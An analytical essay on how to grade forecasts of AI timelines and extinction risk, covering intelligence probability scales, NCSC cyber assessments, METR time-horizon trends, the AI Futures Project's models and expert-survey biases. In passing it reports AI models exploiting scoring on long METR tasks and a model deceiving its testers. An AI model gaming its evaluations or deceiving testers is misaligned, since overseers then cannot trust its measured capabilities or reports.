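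A more basic fault for AI extinction is that the lists don't separate very small probabilities. On the British list, "remote chance" covers the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%". The American list starts at 1%, so it has no term for the superforecasters' figure. These lists suit questions such as whether an army will cross a border this month, where the difference between one chance in 30 and one in 300 matters little, but most of the argument about a tail risk is over differences of that size.

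Numeric probabilities would solve this, and people have proposed them for decades. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, argued that they are more precise than words, that others can score them afterwards, and that they encourage analysts to assess events someone can later confirm. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with them in 1976, but most analysts kept using words. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites interviews in which Canadian analysts worried that a number would be hard to calculate for a one-off event and might mislead readers. Dhami also cites a finding that American analysts had used probability words to express how confident they were, a mixing of probability and confidence that the directive tries to prevent.

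### Can confidence be independent of probability?

American guidance tells analysts to assign probability and confidence independently. Critics argue that this is impossible at the extremes. If analysts put an event at 99%, the true figure can be at most one point higher. If it could easily be much lower, they should not have said 99%. "Almost certain, low confidence" is therefore close to a contradiction. Experiments by Irwin and Mandel also found that both analysts and members of the public treat probability and confidence as related.

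The superforecasters' 0.38% sits at the other end of the scale, so the same objection should apply. Suppose a forecaster holds that probability today and expects to reach a better-informed one later, after seeing far more evidence. The forecaster doesn't know what the later figure will be, but the average of the possible figures, weighted by how likely each is, must equal 0.38%. If the average were higher, the forecaster should raise the estimate now. It follows that the chance of the later figure reaching some value *x* is at most 0.38% divided by *x*:

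- The chance that it reaches 3%, the AI experts' median, is at most about 13%.
- The chance that it reaches 25%, the figure from the "concerned" group in Lohn's example, is at most 1.5%.

A 50% estimate has no such limit. The forecaster could expect later evidence to move it to 1% or 99% with equal chances.

A forecaster who puts the probability at 0.38% can't also say "with low confidence, and it could easily be 25%". Someone who gives the concerned group's 25% even a one-in-ten chance of being right must put the probability at 2.5% or more. This constraint applies to each forecaster's own number, but the tournament's 0.38% is a median, and some of the forecasters may have been much less sure than others.

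But the objection measures uncertainty in percentage points, and for tail risks the ratio matters more. An estimate of 0.38% is consistent with a one-in-eight chance that the better-informed figure is 3% and a seven-in-eight chance that it is practically zero. An official would want very different policies in those two cases. Low confidence in a very small probability is therefore meaningful if the analyst states it as a range on a ratio scale, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 30". The official could not tell from "low confidence" alone which kind of doubt the analyst had.

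Very small estimates also need support. An estimate near 50% may reflect ignorance, as with the untossed coin, but an estimate of 0.38% requires either good evidence or a strong presumption that extinctions are rare and large changes are slow. The skeptics in Lohn's example rely partly on that presumption, and a grader would have to rate it because most of the estimate depends on it.

### An AI extinction forecast in the Admiralty Code

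Under the code's strict definitions, almost every AI extinction estimate would be graded F6. The letter depends on the source's track record, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The digit depends on how the estimate compares with other information about the event, and older NATO standards reserve 6 for new information that can't be compared with anything. The experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38%, Dario Amodei's 10–25% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% would all receive F6. These grades are illustrations, since no intelligence service has published one for an AI extinction forecast.

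A lenient rater could give some of these estimates different grades. Superforecasters have excellent records on other subjects, so their estimate might earn a B for the source. That grade assumes that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI extinction, which needs its own evidence. The digit, which grades the information itself, is harder to improve. Several surveys give medians of 5% or 10%, but they may not confirm one another, because confirmation requires independent sources and the opinions they collected may share the same origins.

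F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for an opinion, so F6 is not the lowest grade, and an F source might turn out to be excellent. GRADE's "very low", by contrast, means that the evidence is weak. F6 seems to describe an AI extinction forecast more accurately, but readers may mistake it for a low grade. When Samet's captains estimated which digit would accompany a source rated F, they thought 6 most likely, then 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their answers for a source rated E followed nearly the same pattern, so they treated an unknown source much like a known bad one. Samet excluded F and 6 from the exercise that turned codes into probabilities, on the grounds that no number could apply to them.

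The digit rates whether a claim is true, but with a 3% forecast, unlike ordinary intelligence, it's also unclear which claim to rate. If the claim is "AI will cause extinction by 2100", the forecaster thinks it very probably false, and a rater who agreed would grade it 5, "improbable", even though both accept the forecast. If the claim is "the probability is 3%", neither extinction nor survival could confirm it, since both are compatible with 3%.

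The code fits a P(doom) poorly because officers use it to grade raw reports. Analysts do not code the conclusions they draw from those reports, and a P(doom) is a conclusion. The observations behind it, such as an engineer's report that a model deceived its testers, are easier to code. The engineer may have a track record, and another laboratory may repeat the test, so the report could earn a B2 or even a B1. A scheme for AI estimates could use a two-part code for such observations and reserve the probability-and-confidence format for forecasts based on them.

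### The UK assessment of AI and cyber attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, already publishes AI forecasts in the language of finished intelligence, using the UK yardstick for its judgements about how AI will help hackers. In its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC expected AI to help mainly with tricking people into giving up access. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025, and stated its assumption that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would happen in the period.

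The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, dropped the earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough and warned that "Technical surprise is likely." The agency now thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws. Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", including one that AI would continue to make parts of hacking more effective and so make attacks more frequent and intense. The agency thought it "highly likely" that this would happen through better versions of existing techniques, not new kinds of attack. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged. It thought advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" up to 2027.

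The yardstick puts that last judgement at 25–35%. But the next sentence, that skilled hackers "will need to remain in the loop", has no probability word. A reader who saw only that sentence would think the agency had ruled out full automation. None of the judgements has a confidence level either, so outsiders cannot tell whether "unlikely" is based on intercepted messages, laboratory tests or general reasoning about the technology.

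The broad judgements have held up well. On 24 November 2026, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This matches the forecast that AI would improve existing techniques. The emphasis on software flaws also looks right. Three weeks earlier, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted the agency's head as saying that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, though officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But these were the safer predictions. The claim that AI would make "elements" of hacking more effective was hard to get wrong, so attaching "almost certainly" to it gave readers little they could not have guessed.

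The judgement on full automation was riskier, and later developments have made it look less secure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task that AI models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by nearly 6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. Attackers in several sectors are also using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out much of an attack, running on cheap open models. The NCSC had expected open models to lower the barrier for less skilled groups.

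The assessment did not define "advanced", so it is unclear whether any of this counts as a fully automated advanced attack. The agency could fairly say that its judgement still stands because the reported attacks use known weaknesses, while an opponent could cite the agents as evidence that the judgement has failed. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the start or the end of that year. A forecast of an undefined event can't be scored, whatever probability word it uses. Brown and Shuford expected numbers to reduce this problem.

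In November 2026 the NCSC published a successor to its 2027 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. A December post is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The 2027 assessment therefore stayed current for about eighteen months, less than the period it was meant to cover. A grade on an AI forecast would need a review within a similar time or sooner.

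News reports can also change the probability words. In its 2026 annual report the NCSC judged it "highly likely", or 80–90%, that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The summary of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) changed this to "likely", which means 55–75% on the yardstick, and broadened the claim to AI cyberattacks in general. The headline used "will" and gave no probability.

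## Rating the source and the method behind an estimate

Rating an estimate by where it was published is quick, but it can miss weaknesses in the estimate itself. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site on AI risk, scores pages from 1 to 5 for credibility, and a post on the discussion forum LessWrong can inherit the forum's score of 3, labelled "Good". One post with that score is Aorou's *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?* (2022). Aorou first put the chance of doom at 80%, then cut it to 20–40% after separating extinction from outcomes that are merely bad, and expected the number to be wrong. The site's summary describes the post as limited in analytical depth, but the score doesn't reflect this.

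The same rule would give a 3 to ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another LessWrong post that reruns METR's analysis of AI task lengths under different assumptions and publishes the code. Readers' votes don't separate the two posts correctly either, since Aorou's question has 7 points and the re-analysis has 3.

An institution's name is a poor guide to the reliability of its estimates. Language models drafted most of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, and the researchers found and corrected invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts. Rating the report by RAND's reputation would miss both the drafting method and the checks. Sarma and colleagues also note that most work on AGI forecasting appears on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, not in journals. Rating by venue would therefore give the field's most careful models the same grade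 as its casual posts.

Rating the person fails too, because one person can publish very different kinds of numbers, and a rating of that person doesn't help readers choose between them. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's model gave December 2028 for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system better than the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because Lifland expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

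### Extending the trend in task length

Trend extrapolation is the easiest method to take apart, because the data are public. The task length that an AI system completes half the time is its 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times people on software tasks, has each AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

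p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 0.5 for a task of length *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 0.8.

METR (2026) warns that a horizon measures how much human labour an AI system can replace, not how long the system can work unattended. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR also warns that the figures are imprecise. The estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

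The intervals are wide because the tests include few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. By March 2026 the problem was worse. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the leading models could solve nearly all the tests and that METR had often estimated the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them.

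Two further problems affect the long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and then corrected a mistake in the fitting. It also reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate because the AI had exploited the scoring.

METR has since added much longer tasks. In its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that AI models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons double every 3.6 months, but gives no error bars for either figure. METR earlier estimated the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to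 2025, and at 129 days (interval 104 to 158) for the period after 2023.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. When ErnestScribbler allowed for that uncertainty, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short.

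A doubling may also mean different things at different points on the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the usual assumption held up fairly well.

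The weakest step is turning the trend into a date. The table below shows when AI systems would complete half of the tasks of each length. It starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Doubling time | A month of human work | A year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 129 days | August 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
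| 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |

If the starting horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every date moves by only about four months at the fastest rate, so the wide error bars matter less than they seem to. Returning to the seven-month doubling time delays the one-year milestone by more than a year and a half. Setting the mark of human-level AI at three years instead of one month moves the date by a similar amount, and METR's data can't settle that choice. A grader could reasonably give the doubling time a high rating, the current horizon a lower one, and an arrival date based on them a poor one.

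### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project builds on the same trend and has published its assumptions in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2027* described fully automated coding leading to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and then at 75%.

The original model's most important assumption was the shape of the growth curve. In some simulations the horizon doubled at a steady rate, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach a 2,000-hour horizon.

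| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal argues that the date forecast by AI 2027's accelerating curve barely depends on how capable AI is at the start. Starting with a system that can do only one-second tasks delays that date by just seven months. titotal also argues that the curve has little evidence behind it and fits past data badly.

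The forecasters accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but they defended the assumption that the trend accelerates. They argued that people can work on tasks of almost any length, so an AI system that matched people at everything would have an unlimited horizon, and the trend must bend upward before then. That is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

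Later data have not settled the matter. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of that year. The doubling time has since shortened, as acceleration implies. But *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, forecast that the faster growth would be temporary, slowing in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

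The project has published several revisions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly on the basis of measurements. He also cut the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, based on his impression of how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was. If the doubling time stays at four months, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

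By August the forecasters had concluded that time horizons were a poor anchor. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also write that disagreement about the growth curve leads to "vastly different predictions", which concedes much of titotal's case. Their preferred input became coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

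months to automated coder = *D* × log₂[(*U** − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

*U* is the uplift today, *U** is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *U*, 20 for *U** and 5 for *D*. The ratio in brackets is then 19. Growth by that ratio takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version gives May 2028.

Anyone can now change one input and see how the date changes. The alternative inputs below come from evidence the forecasters discuss, and the dates come from the formula.

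| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

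The size of today's uplift matters most, and it is hard to measure. METR thinks its study understates uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Self-reports probably overstate it. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement somewhere between these sources.

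Kokotajlo was struck that three anchors (time horizons, uplift and company revenue) gave almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model.

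The forecast dates moved again after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At this harder milestone, a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution from 1.2 to 2.4 times.

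Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. They published the new forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors. They had also changed methods. Selecting only the model runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028.

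Outsiders can't check the most important input because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes its estimate better than an outsider's guess, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for a number that changed every forecast in the project.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
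| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence | During 2027, in a scenario |
| Model behind *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| All the project's forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

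Forecasters who ignored new measurements would deserve a lower grade, so frequent revision is not a fault by itself. But the revisions show how long any one date is likely to last. The milestone also changes from row to row, so the dates don't form a single series.

### What the date refers to

GRADE lowers the rating of evidence that doesn't match the question, and most disputes about AI timelines involve such a mismatch. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widespread products and from measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, and economists usually forecast the effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. Electric power didn't raise productivity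 across American manufacturing until two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software instantly, but a forecast of the capability still can't substitute for a forecast of the effects.

Forecasters define the capability in many ways. Some mean AI that matches a typical worker in most occupations, while the AI Futures Project's "top-expert-dominating AI" must be better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Wording can matter a great deal. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for two descriptions of full automation were 69 years apart.

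Forecasting platforms can't score a question such as "When will AGI arrive?" until someone specifies which observable event will count. That event has to be concrete, so it is usually narrower and easier to achieve than what people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform forecasts earlier than those from expert surveys that use broader definitions. The Metaculus median of about 2033, from early 2026, is a forecast of when the platform's criteria will be met. A grader should rate it fairly well for that purpose, and lower as a forecast of when AI will be able to do most human work.

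Conditions can change what a forecast predicts as much as definitions do. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Some of its forecasters had assumed that nobody would, although the project's documentation implied otherwise. They then agreed that every date would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. An official who wants to know when a system will actually appear needs a different date, probably a later one.

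METR's trend also has a directness problem, because its tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from an index of other tests, and the companies' figures don't come from METR's procedure.

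Even so, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the current rate. Forecasters could add that much to their dates if horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's. But Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, in which case the delay would keep lengthening.

### Attempts to grade the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed the methods researchers had used to estimate how likely various threats to humanity's survival are. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and its usefulness for communication and policy. No method was best for every purpose. They also found that people in the field often cited figures from poor applications of a method when better applications existed. That supports grading the individual estimate,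 since a survey or a model can be well or badly made.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed timeline models and forecasts in 2023, and members of its team weighted each one by how much they trusted it. The weights were personal judgements, but publishing them let readers see which forecasts the reviewers thought strongest and substitute their own weights.

The closest existing attempt at a grade is a table in the 2026 RAND report, in which Sarma and colleagues rate six signals about the arrival of AGI.

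| Signal | Rating | Main limitation, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power used for training | High | Computing power alone does not guarantee ability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of timelines to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | The pattern may break with new designs or tests |
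| Specific timeline predictions | Low | No track record, and results depend heavily on inputs |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Economists and AI researchers don't agree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Scaling laws are the regular improvements in a model's performance as developers increase its computing power and data. A note under the table states that the ratings cover the consistency and independence of each signal, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". "High" for computing power therefore means that the growth is well established, but it doesn't support any particular year for AGI. The top row is not an endorsement of models built on computing trends, whose output belongs in the "low" row.

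Some of the high ratings are debatable even on those terms. The report warns that the companies investing most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest, so their spending and forecasts may reinforce each other. It also warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Both points are reasons not to rate investment and the shift in timelines highly for independence. The table gives no rule for deciding between "medium" and "high", so another rater could not easily reproduce the results.

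The table has the same problem as GRADE. Every specific date gets "low", whether it comes from a model with published inputs or from a sentence in an interview, so the table can't help someone choose between two dates. It does help a planner decide which kinds of signal to watch.

### Questions for separating estimates

A grader could separate them on method with six questions:

1. **What event would make the estimate right, and under what conditions?** Aorou's number fell from 80% to 20–40% when its author answered this.
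2. **Can someone else recalculate the number from the published inputs?** The August uplift formula passes. The November forecast passes only in part, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind its main input.
3. **Which input moves the answer most, and did anyone measure it?** Precise data on the other inputs can't make up for a guess here.
4. **How far does the answer move under another reasonable assumption?** A forecaster who publishes only one growth curve has hidden the most important part of the uncertainty.
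5. **How closely does the thing measured match the claim the number supports?** The same estimate can earn a good rating for one claim and a poor one for another.
6. **Has anyone outside the team tried to break the method, and what changed afterwards?** titotal's critique, and the corrections that followed, are reasons to trust the later versions of the AI Futures model more than the first.

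## Rating sample size and independence

News reports on surveys usually give the number of respondents and little else about the sample. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a misleading question, an unrepresentative group or a mistake that the whole group shares.

Random error is the chance difference between a sample and the whole group. A poll of ten researchers may happen to include three unusually worried ones, whereas in a poll of a thousand the unusual answers mostly cancel out. The benefit of a larger sample shrinks quickly, as the surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues show. In 2022, 149 researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their average answer was 15.7%, with a standard error (the typical gap between a random sample's average and the whole group's)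 of 1.8 percentage points. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, with an average of 16.2% and a standard error of 0.6 points. The median was 5% both times.

The extra respondents made the average more precise but did not make researchers better at predicting extinction. Grace and colleagues similarly say that the narrower band around their 2023 forecast of dates reflects a larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging".

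### Who answered

For the 2023 wave of their survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 addresses that worked, 2,778 (15%) produced a reply. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. The 2047 forecast for machines that beat people at every task is based on 1,714 answers, the 2116 forecast for full automation of labour on 774, and each of 39 forecasts about narrower tasks on about 250.

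These are still the latest published results. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey that a 2024 wave has taken place and that its results are "coming soon".

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. A larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. But results from a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be badly biased. On the question about losing control of AI, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. Any narrower range depends on evidence that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

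Grace and colleagues have a fair amount of evidence about whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The researchers also looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming, since respondents who had studied there gave a higher median chance of extinction (10%, against 5% for Europe and North America).

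AI Impacts' best argument is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of worried specialists can't explain the headline figure. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%.

None of this reveals the opinions of the 85% who did not respond. The invitations linked to earlier surveys and named the organisers' institutions, so some people could have guessed the theme and replied, or declined, because of their beliefs. The 5% median is unlikely to be badly wrong as a summary of researchers' opinions, but the share of researchers above 10% is less certain. Bostrom and Müller (2025), reporting on a 2012–13 survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, set a stricter standard when they told the researchers they invited that the results would reflect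 the field only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

### What the wording does

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways. Every respondent got the first question below, which asked them to split 100% among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, and one of the other three questions at random.

| Outcome in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
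|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The last row is inconsistent with the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. The gap between the two averages is 2.7 times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a specific mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The sample is large enough to show that the wording matters, but it doesn't show which wording produces the better answer.

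Dates are even more sensitive, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 shows. Both of those questions also came in two formats. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and half gave the chance for set years. For the "every task" question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date combines the two with equal weight.

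Disagreements like these reveal a minimum error before the outcome is known. If one estimate is 17 years and another is 34, at least one must be off by 8.5 years or more. For 2047 and 2116, at least one must be off by more than 34 years, provided the two questions describe the same event. Grace and colleagues aren't sure that they do. Only the "every task" question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the other question came after questions about specific jobs.

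A survey's timeline also depends on its analysts' choices, which a larger sample can't settle. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the answers into a timeline takes two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and then pooling the curves, and that both require judgement.

Other surveys suggest that the extinction figures depend on more than these four wordings. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from two 2018 conferences, and 373 answered a similar question about long-run impact. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of low-probability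 events gave much lower estimates. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but this survey did not test it.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk

The best-known statistic about expert opinion on AI risk comes from the 2022 wave. The technology critic Tristan Harris publicised it by saying that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction through a failure to control AI at 10% or more. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated a shorter version in *Time*.

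*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* reports that AI Impacts sent its survey to 4,271 people and 738 replied, but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI. Their median was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or more. The critique puts the response rate at 4%, but this misreads the design. AI Impacts randomly chose who would see that version of the question, so the 162 are a fair sample of the 738, and the relevant response rate is 17%. With 162 people, the sampling error on the share who gave 10% or more is about eight percentage points either way. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, the median was again 10%.

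The claim has other faults. The question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and this version of the question drew the highest answers. The claim also attributes to "AI researchers" the views of the minority who replied. On the broader question about long-run impact, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that another 25% gave it no chance. In 2023, the share giving it at least a 10% chance fell to 38%. It would be accurate to say that between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered in 2023, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

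Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic than the current speed or a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted that far in three years, but a grader would still need to compare the invitation lists, response rates and questions before attributing the difference to a change of mind. For example, "stopping" was not one of the options in 2023.

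### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Suppose that a well-informed forecaster would give some answer to a survey question, and call the distance between a respondent's answer and that one the respondent's error. Let *σ*² be the variance of the errors and *r* the average correlation between the errors of two respondents. When we average *n* answers, the variance of the average contains *n* terms of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rσ*², all divided by *n*²:

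variance of the average = (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

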